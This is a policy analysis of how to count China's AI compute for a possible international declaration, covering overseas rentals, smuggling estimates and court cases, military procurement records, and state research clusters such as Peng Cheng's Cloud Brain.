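| Chips | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips in Johor, rented to ByteDance | Malaysia | United States | China |
| A Japanese company's chips in Japan, rented to Tencent | Japan | Japan | China |
| A Chinese company's own cluster in Malaysia | Malaysia | China | China |

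Location is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit a building and count what is inside. Some host governments are starting to collect this data. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But if China declared only the chips on its own territory, even an accurate declaration would leave out between a quarter and a third of the compute its companies use, based on King's and Zakaria's figures, including many of the best chips that Chinese developers train on. If Malaysia was not part of the agreement, nobody would declare the chips there.

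Location needs a careful definition because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but a Chinese declaration might leave out chips stored or installed there.

Counting chips by owner would follow the purchase records, but a Chinese company could keep its chips off China's list by buying them through a partner abroad. INF Tech's deal worked much like this, although the operator was apparently a genuine customer of Nvidia's suppliers and not a front. If a Chinese company set up a subsidiary in Singapore to own a cluster, the agreement would have to specify whether the subsidiary or its parent counted as the owner.

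A rule based on users would come closest to measuring how much compute Chinese developers have, which is what other governments want to know. It is also the hardest to apply because users change. A company could rent 30,000 chips for three months, train a model and return them before the date of the declaration. It could rent through an intermediary, or rent chips itself and resell the time to a bank in Thailand. The user rule would also remove chips from China's total whenever a Chinese cloud company rented them to a foreign customer. Counting chip-hours over a year would solve the timing problem, but the figures could not then be compared with a count of chips on the mainland.

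The worst outcome would be for each government to choose its own rule. If China declared chips by location and Japan declared them by user, Tencent's 15,000 B200s would appear on neither list. If the two governments swapped rules, the chips would appear on both, and adding the lists together would count 37,500 H100e twice.

An agreement could avoid this by counting each chip in the country where it is located and also recording its owner and main users. Each chip would then appear once, and China's use of chips abroad could still be added up from other countries' lists. This would only work if the main host countries took part and their data center operators knew who their customers were. Malaysia's planned disclosures, as the minister described them, cover chips and electricity but not users.

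The US rule may supply some of the missing names. Exporters are now expected to keep records of a data center's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). License applications should also identify large Chinese users. Together, these records could form the first reasonably complete list of big overseas rentals, though the US government would hold it. The list would still miss sites below the threshold, data centers in the United States and providers that hide their customers. China's government could compile its own list by asking ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent what they rent, and the two governments could then compare their lists.

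## Smuggled and gray-market chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of restricted Nvidia chips into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the compute in publicly alleged cases, and no court has yet ruled on how many chips reached China in either.

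### Scaling up from the known cases

The estimate combines two models. The first starts with twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI found in indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e, Megaspeed for 111,000, and the other ten for about 30,000.

The model first reduces this total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up elsewhere. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the chips that Megaspeed cannot account for. It then takes off roughly another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. The median rate is about 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent. (A footnote gives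 the upper end as 60 percent.)

A simplified version, using the middle of each range, looks like this:

0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table shows the simplified calculation with other detection rates and other counts for the two big cases. The low count includes half of the Supermicro servers and no Megaspeed chips, and the high count includes all the servers and chips from both cases.

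| Detection rate | Low reading, H100e | Middle reading, H100e | High reading, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100,000 | 190,000 | 280,000 |
| 25% | 320,000 | 610,000 | 900,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 2.3 million |

In the middle column, changing only the detection rate reproduces almost the whole published range, so better evidence about the known cases would narrow the estimate only a little.

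Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch drew on studies in which about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud was detected. It reasonably expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. Large schemes may also be easier to discover than small ones. If so, the known cases contain more than a quarter of the smuggled compute, and the total is lower than the model suggests.

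A very large scheme can still stay out of public view for a long time. Prosecutors made the Supermicro charges public in March 2026, six weeks before Epoch published its list, and those charges doubled the amount of compute on it. New cases have followed, including one in early October, when US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). At the average price in the Supermicro case, those servers would amount to about 17,000 H100e.

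### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with it with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

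Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board. His trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

Supermicro is not a defendant. In its first response, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policy and that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor. In August, Supermicro added that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, Constantin reports. Nvidia said strict compliance was a top priority.

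Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but how much compute reached China is still uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, from April and May 2025. At the case's average price, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure on the list. Prosecutors say that "most" of the servers went to China, so the model uses a share of at least half.

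### The Megaspeed investigation

The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, since 2023. Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 111,000 H100e because most seem to be Blackwells. But the missing chips could be in storage or in a country other than China, so the model includes the possibility that none went to China.

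No prosecutor has announced charges against Megaspeed. In mid-November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement about their investigation, which Commerce opened in 2024. The Justice Department now leads the criminal side. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company the next month. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list at about the same time. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six separate investigations of chip smuggling.

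On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist that Zhipu is also on. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion took place.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the company has also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

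Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating Megaspeed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said officials were looking at whether the company had broken Singaporean law, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported chips on to other countries. Such exports have required a permit since July 2025, and the subsidiary never received one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*. The customs records that Malaysian officials are checking could show whether the 50,000 chips left Malaysia.

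### Counting sellers inside China

The second model covers the gray market itself. Journalists could observe this market because sellers have to find customers, and selling these chips is not illegal in China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

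From such reports, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. Each handled somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and possibly far more during the months in 2025 when the US had halted H20 sales. The model also assumes that these sellers handled about 82 percent of all smuggled chips, because some buyers arranged their own imports. With the midpoints for 2024 (on a logarithmic scale, since the ranges are so wide), the calculation is:

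75 sellers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The model's median estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakest input is sales per seller, which has a nearly sixtyfold range based on a few interviews. Sellers also have some reason to exaggerate their sales.

The best-documented period is the spring and early summer of 2025. The Financial Times reported that the gray market moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months, which Epoch converts to 44,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate for the whole of 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or an average of 120,000 a quarter. If that estimate is right, either the newspaper found only about a third of the trade in those months or sales were much higher in the rest of the year.

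### Why the blend looks more certain than it is

Epoch AI combined the models by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging the two, giving more weight to the model based on known cases. The median of these averages was 660,000 H100e. This is higher than the simple average of 530,000 and 700,000 because both models allow for a few very large values, which pull the averages up.

Averaging also narrowed the range. One model's range begins at 180,000 and the other's at 230,000, but the blend's begins at 290,000, since the average is low only when both draws are low. This method treats the two models' errors as independent, but the models share press reports and assumptions about the mix of chips, so if one is too high, the other may well be too. Choosing one model at random for each draw, instead of averaging, would give a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

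Epoch also considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but the model based on known cases gives about a one in five chance that it is lower, judging by its published range. A range starting at 200,000 is therefore safer for estimating how much a Chinese declaration could omit.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates are of similar size. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, but its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria later estimated the number for 2025 in ChinaTalk.

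| Estimate | 2024, chips | 2024, H100e | 2025, chips | 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The three estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because they assume different mixes of chip models. CNAS thought about a third of the chips in 2024 were older A100s, which are about a third as fast as an H100. Zakaria used CNAS's number of chips but counted each as an H100. With CNAS's mix, his total of 452,000 H100e would fall to about 415,000. For 2025, Epoch assumed a larger share of Blackwells than Zakaria did.

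The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence because they are not independent. Zakaria's 2024 figure is CNAS's median. Epoch took its seller numbers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, and all three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. A mistake in CNAS's estimate would have carried over into the other two.

A single news story can also change an estimate substantially. News of the Supermicro charges raised the median of Zakaria's simulation for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

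As a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can advertise chips they do not yet have.

Two senior Biden administration officials gave a much lower figure of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That is within CNAS's range for 2024 but well below Epoch's, which starts at 66,000. The officials may have had better information than the researchers, but it seems more likely that they counted only chips for which they had direct evidence. The Supermicro charges alone involve some 80,000 chips, though many of those shipments came after the officials had left government.

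### Customs and shipping records

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on detection rates or sellers' claims. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

The amount of compute the $3.2 billion gap represents depends on the servers. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the money would buy about 180,000 H100e. If the servers contained only H100s at $25,000 each, it would buy about 130,000. Either amount is between a fifth and a third of the 660,000 estimate, and would have come through a single route. Neither can be added to the total from known cases, because the gap and those cases may include some of the same servers.

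The Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one, which is hard to explain by accounting alone. Two countries' records of the same trade do often disagree. When goods pass through Hong Kong, for instance, one customs office may record where they were made and the other where they were sent next. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. Even so, the data make a total of only 25,000 chips look unlikely. They cannot show whether the true figure is nearer 300,000 H100e or a million.

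Malaysia's own imports are less informative. The country imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The figures raised suspicions that chips were moving on to China, but companies such as ByteDance were also expanding in Malaysian data centers at the time, so much of the increase may be chips that stayed there.

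At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough for about 540 H100s at $25,000 each, or less than 0.1 percent of Epoch's median. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in documents and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Its findings confirm that restricted chips reach China but can't be used to estimate the total.

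### Planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Some Chinese government documents also mention restricted chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that plans for 39 data centers in western China specified more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved the data centers in the last quarter of 2024. The US had already banned sales of both chips to China by then. Neither Xinjiang nor Qinghai is in any of the eight hubs of the national computing network.

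About 70 percent of the capacity, or 80,500 chips, was meant for one state-owned data center in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, Tom's Hardware reports. The data center would have had about as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site, enough to finish the example run of 10^26 operations in 36 days. The company Nyocor planned a much smaller project with 5,000 H100s, starting with 2,000.

Approval of a plan does not show that anyone obtained the chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 of them, or that the smaller number already in the country had gone to large central sites, according to excerpts on the link blog skybrian-links. US officials doubted that any smuggling network could deliver so many. The order would have equaled two thirds of all the chips that Epoch estimates smugglers brought in during 2024. Nvidia said that building data centers with such chips was risky and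 impractical because the company would not support them.

Construction at Yiwu was under way in July 2025, but no later public account seems to show what the owners installed there. They may have changed their plans, because the rule that state-funded data centers must use Chinese chips also applied to unfinished projects. If officials enforced it at Yiwu, the owners probably never bought most of the 115,000 chips.

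Even so, the documents matter for a declaration because they show that developers named restricted chips to Chinese officials, who approved the projects anyway. Smuggled chips may therefore be in authorized data centers, some of them state-owned, and local governments may already have records of the chips. Chinese customs data on servers from Malaysia suggest the same.

### Why owners might leave these chips out

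A domestic list is fairly safe for the owner of smuggled chips, because trading them breaks American law but not Chinese law. Under an international agreement, though, the US government would also see the list. It could then put the owner on the Entity List, and the Megaspeed decision shows that it will do this because of risk, without announcing that it has proved a violation. A company such as Tencent, which wants licensed H200s and rents American chips abroad, could lose access to far more compute than it had declared.

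The owner's suppliers would have even more to fear. A list of chip types, quantities and sites could help American investigators trace purchases, and US prosecutors have already charged people in such cases. A buyer that wanted more chips would be unlikely to expose its source. Moonshot denied any part in the rental deal for B300 servers in Qingyang, which suggests that even an indirect connection can be sensitive.

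Some owners might also prefer to hide these chips from their own government, since a state-funded data center with smuggled H100s might be breaking the rules on using Chinese chips. Beijing has a reason to leave them out too, because a complete list would show Washington how badly its export controls had failed and perhaps which gaps to close.

An estimate of Chinese AI compute that excludes smuggled chips would miss many of the best chips in the country. Smuggled chips are mostly H100s, H200s and Blackwells, while the typical legal import is an H20. Developers want them partly because Nvidia's software is better than its Chinese competitors'. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, though developers may have trained many of the others on Nvidia chips they bought legally.

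It is much less clear how many smuggled chips are in clusters large enough for frontier training. One reported $120 million order was for 2,400 H100s. That is nearly enough to pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 100 days, and a US official has alleged that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells for that kind of work. But a training run of 10^26 operations would need the chips from twelve such orders in one place. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

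Other governments could discover a large omission by comparing Nvidia's chip sales with the stock declared by the main importing countries and looking for a gap. This is how Bloomberg found that Megaspeed could not account for 50,000 chips. The comparison would require Singapore, Malaysia and other countries in the region to take part, and a gap would still not prove that the missing chips were in China.

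## Compute of the military and the defense universities

Public records show China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the universities that work for it buying and renting AI chips dozens at a time. These published purchases and rentals total anywhere from under 100 to about 3,500 H100e, at most 0.2 percent of the compute in mainland China. The military's classified purchases leave no public record, so how much more compute it has is unknown.

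### How researchers find the purchases

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases online because it wants bids from civilian companies. A unit first publishes a request describing what it needs, and later an award notice naming the winner. Researchers download these documents in bulk, use keyword searches or a language model to pick out the ones about AI, and read those.

The number of AI-related tenders a study finds depends heavily on how it filters procurement records. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) drew on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 and flagged 1,617 tenders with two Chinese keywords for "smart" and "intelligence". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combined keywords with a language model and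 found more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 alone. It included requests for drones, virtual reality and data systems, but left most requests for semiconductors to a later study. The requests are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check the work.

Awards give a rough ceiling on what the PLA could have bought openly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 with a stated value add up to $535.5 million. If the PLA had spent all of that on H200s at $27,000 each, it would have bought about 20,000 chips, or 27,000 if the awards without a stated value were of similar size. Both totals are below the 29,000 H100s needed for the example run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and the awards also had to pay for software, robots and many other things.

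A procurement notice does not prove that the chips arrived. In June 2026, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced the largest study of military chip purchases so far, but the records behind it do not show whether restricted chips reached the military, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Some tenders failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to readvertise some requests for American AI hardware in another form, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Adding up notices would count those chips twice. Awards are better evidence than requests because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill an order before naming it the winner.

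Many purchases would never turn up in such a search:

- Classified tenders are missing altogether. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may later get invitation-only or sole-source work.
- A defense contractor can buy chips on its own account and deliver a finished system.
- Some chips are hidden in other orders. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing obtained a promise of four Nvidia workstations as part of a construction contract, The Wire China reports. Other units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands.
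- Cloud contracts often give hours or money instead of a number of chips.

The largest gap in this evidence may be Chinese-made chips, since most of these studies search for Nvidia's model names. The PLA requires domestic technology in many of its procurement requests, and the Jamestown Foundation, a policy group, found that the military had awarded contracts to companies that advertised their use of Huawei's AI chips. Nobody has published a count of the military's Huawei Ascend chips, which could easily outnumber its Nvidia chips.

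### Documented purchases

WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name an accelerator model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. If each of these 322 mentions represented one server with eight chips, and every supplier delivered, the buyers would have about 2,600 chips, or about 1,200 H100e. This estimate is rough because one record can name two models and some orders were larger or smaller than a single server.

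The individual cases with a known number of chips are small.

| Buyer | Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Force unit, Beijing | January 2024 | 4 servers with A100s | Requested |
| Central Military Commission, logistics department | July 2024 | 4 H100s | Notice of intent |
| Same department | January 2025 | 8 H100s | Notice of intent |
| PLA research laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s | Requested |
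| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100s | Bought |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800s | Bought |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2026 | 16 H200s, at least 40 A100s and A800s | Rented |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200s | Bought |

The New York Times describes the Cyberspace Force request, which required the servers to run a password-cracking program. Burgiss (2025), in *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, found the two logistics notices. In the second, the buyer requested "genuine licensed products" although US rules already barred the sale. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, is the source for the laboratory's request.

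The three universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which do much of China's defense research. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports Harbin's purchase, and Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports the other two universities' contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical bought H200s for its management school from a little-known local supplier. It paid about $61,500 for each, more than twice Nvidia's reported asking price for large Chinese buyers.

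Assuming eight chips per A100 server, the systems in the table have about 130 chips in total, with the combined speed of 75 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they would take more than a century to finish the example run.

Broader reviews found purchases of the same size. Between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, enough to fill seven ordinary servers, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). C4ADS writes that most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry, but most of the examples it published appear to be civilian. Four A100s went to CAICT, the ministry think tank that also studies AI data centers, and other orders were for a hospital's medical AI and for remote control at a container terminal. The 56 chips are a minimum for one kind of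 buyer over half a year, and an unknown number of them have no military use.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified seven universities that wanted H200s and more than 25 universities and laboratories with defense links that used or wanted older Nvidia chips. Many sought a single server, and Bloomberg found no sign that any of them wanted a large number. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids to supply blacklisted or military buyers since 2022. The average contract was worth about $250,000, roughly the price of nine H200s, and not every contract included Nvidia products.

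### The 474-node cluster

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the PLA itself, awarded by far the largest contract. It was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) and went to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 servers. WireScreen does not give the type or number of chips in its announcement, so the servers might contain only ordinary processors.

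Each node cost about $116,000, too little for eight H100s, which would cost $200,000 at $25,000 each. Spending the entire sum on H100s at that price would have bought NUDT 2,200 of them, which sets an upper limit on the purchase's compute. Eight A100s per node would fit the budget better and give about 3,800 chips, equal to 1,200 H100e.

Even with 2,200 H100s, the example run would take 3.6 years, but the same cluster could pre-train a smaller model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in about 130 days. So on the most generous assumptions, NUDT could train a model a few months behind the frontier, if it had the data and the engineers. Adding this cluster to the 1,200 H100e from WireScreen's other records gives about 3,400 H100e, close to the upper end of the documented range.

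### Civilian clouds and open models

The military's own chips may say little about how much compute it can use. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan for GPU time to Paratera, a listed company that sells access to other people's computers. A research university recently obtained H800s for 10 yuan per chip-hour, according to Reuters. At that price the contract would pay for

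20 million ÷ 10 = 2 million chip-hours

which is nearly three quarters of the time DeepSeek reported for training V3, or about 230 chips for a year. A framework contract usually sets a maximum, so the PLA may have used much less. The chips stay in a commercial data center, where neither a customs officer nor an inspector counting military hardware would find them.

Northwestern Polytechnical also depends mainly on rented chips. Two of its contracts, for fine-tuning models and for reinforcement learning, cost about 440,000 yuan each and provided eight H200s for seven months. The university paid nearly as much to buy two H200s as it did for both contracts.

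The PLA can also skip most of the training by adapting existing models. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed requests for military systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, including one system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and another for practicing cyberattacks. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading open model for weapons development or cyber operations. The military therefore benefits from frontier models trained on civilian chips, even if it never uses those chips itself.

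Nvidia calls it "silly" to think that the PLA relies on a few dozen second-hand chips, since China has millions of its own. A company spokesman also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but the documented purchases are indeed tiny by that standard. Its argument does little to show how much compute the military has, because researchers cannot trace the Chinese-made chips to military users. Nick Corvino, who estimated China's AI workloads for ChinaTalk, wrote that military use leaves "essentially no public trace".

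Claims that the PLA has a large secret AI cluster are speculation, and none of the procurement studies found one. Cost does not rule one out, however. At $25,000 each, 29,000 H100s would cost about $725 million. That is more than the total of the PLA's AI contract awards with a stated value in 2023 and 2024, but well under 1 percent of a yearly military budget that McFaul and colleagues put at several hundred billion dollars. The PLA could also have bought chips before the export controls began. Reuters could not determine whether the Nvidia chips mentioned in military papers and tenders were bought before then.

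| Compute | Range |
|---|---|
| In published records of the military and defense universities | Fewer than 100 to about 3,500 H100e |
| Everything the military owns, including classified purchases and Chinese-made chips | Not known |
| Civilian compute the military uses | At least dozens of rented chips; total not known |
| Civilian compute in mainland China that it could in principle use | About 2 million H100e |

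### Military exemptions

Governments rarely let foreigners count their military equipment. China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, covers only nuclear facilities that China has offered for inspection. Chinese and American negotiators would probably both want an exemption for military compute. The amount of compute this removed from a declaration would depend on whether the exemption covered chips by owner, location or use.

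The narrowest exemption would cover only chips that the armed forces own. It would exclude NUDT's cluster but not the machines at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, which are under MIIT. If the published records were nearly complete, this exemption would leave out very little compute. But a government could transfer a civilian cluster to a military unit on paper, and 29,000 H100e would be only about 1.5 percent of the national stock, far too little for an outsider to notice when estimates of that stock range from 1.1 to 3 million.

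If military sites were exempt, inspectors could still visit every other building, so a hidden cluster would have to be on a base. But the exemption would apply no matter who owned the chips, so a private company could put its own there. An exemption for military use would be the hardest to limit. Paratera's suppliers might run a job for the PLA one week and for a university the next, and a small defense contract could become a reason to close an entire commercial data center to inspectors.

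Negotiators could limit the damage with a cap. Each state might keep up to 10,000 H100e off the detailed list if it declared the total. Such a reserve would take about 290 days to complete the example run, though it could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in a month. The cap would be easier to check for new chips with known buyers than for chips already in the country.

Even a bare total could be awkward for Beijing if it separated American chips from Chinese ones. Companies applying for a US license to export H200s must confirm that the chips will not go to a military user. If Beijing reported H200s in its military reserve, it would be admitting that such an assurance was false or that someone had smuggled the chips in, so it might prefer to leave them out of the total as well.

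## State research clusters at the edge of the network

China's state laboratories and supercomputing centers have some of the country's best-known computers, but they don't necessarily declare them. The largest, a cluster of about 100,000 Chinese accelerators in Zhengzhou, is part of the national dispatch system and probably has enough raw speed to train a frontier model. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which hosts the national monitoring platform, announced a large cluster in 2023, but it is unclear whether it was ever built. Other state centers kept some of the world's fastest supercomputers off the main international ranking for years.

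### Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain machines

Peng Cheng Laboratory calls its AI computers Cloud Brain. The first, from 2019, used Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. For Cloud Brain II, the laboratory switched to Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng processors. The first phase had 100 PFLOPS, and the laboratory and Huawei planned to reach 1,000 PFLOPS a year later, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reports that the larger version moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen in September 2020.

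The laboratory wanted the machine for large models from the start. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao 2020), its director, Gao Wen, said that one of the laboratory's aims was to have enough compute to pre-train such models, and argued that they should be open source. In 2021 the laboratory and Huawei used 2,048 of the Ascend chips to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, which was very large for its time. The machine is small by today's standards. If its 1,000 PFLOPS are at FP16, it is about half as fast as the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3.

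Gao announced a much larger successor in November 2023. Cloud Brain III would use Huawei's Ascend 910C and have up to 16,000 PFLOPS, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). Gao said it would probably be the world's largest AI computing platform. At FP16, 16,000 PFLOPS would take about 20,000 chips and equal 16,000 H100e. The laboratory expected to open Cloud Brain III in late 2024 or early 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. Huawei may have delivered the chips late or sold them to other customers, or the laboratory may have finished the machine without announcing it.

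A different project in Shenzhen could be mistaken for Cloud Brain III. In March 2026 the city switched on a 14,000-PFLOPS cluster built only with Chinese technology, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026). It combines an older section of 3,000 PFLOPS with a new one of 11,000. The city and approximate size match, but this isn't enough to show that they are the same machine. The new project is described as a 10,000-card cluster, which would mean 1,400 TFLOPS per card, well above an H100 at FP16. Either it has considerably more than 10,000 cards or its capacity is stated at a lower precision.

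### Monitoring the laboratory that hosts the monitor

Peng Cheng Laboratory owns AI compute and also hosts the system that collects data on other owners' compute. People's Daily calls that system a "test platform", and the National Data Administration still plans to turn it into a fully working platform.

Connecting Cloud Brain to the platform should be easy. The laboratory would not have to reveal its workload to an outside organization, whereas having to do so is one reason a private company might refuse. The laboratory also has no shareholders who would object to sharing its chips. But Deng Qing's public description of the system did not mention the laboratory's own machines. Like the private cluster in Langfang, Cloud Brain is in a hub region but outside the hub's designated data center cluster, so it is unclear whether the platform monitors it or can send it jobs.

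The Chinese government backs the laboratory and can ask it about Cloud Brain directly, so it has little need for the platform's data on the system. The laboratory's double role matters more to a foreign government. If the laboratory reported its own compute to a platform on its own premises, nobody independent would have checked the entry, and the laboratory could also easily leave a machine out. There is no sign that it has done so, but an agreement that relied on the platform's data would need someone else to inspect the laboratory's clusters.

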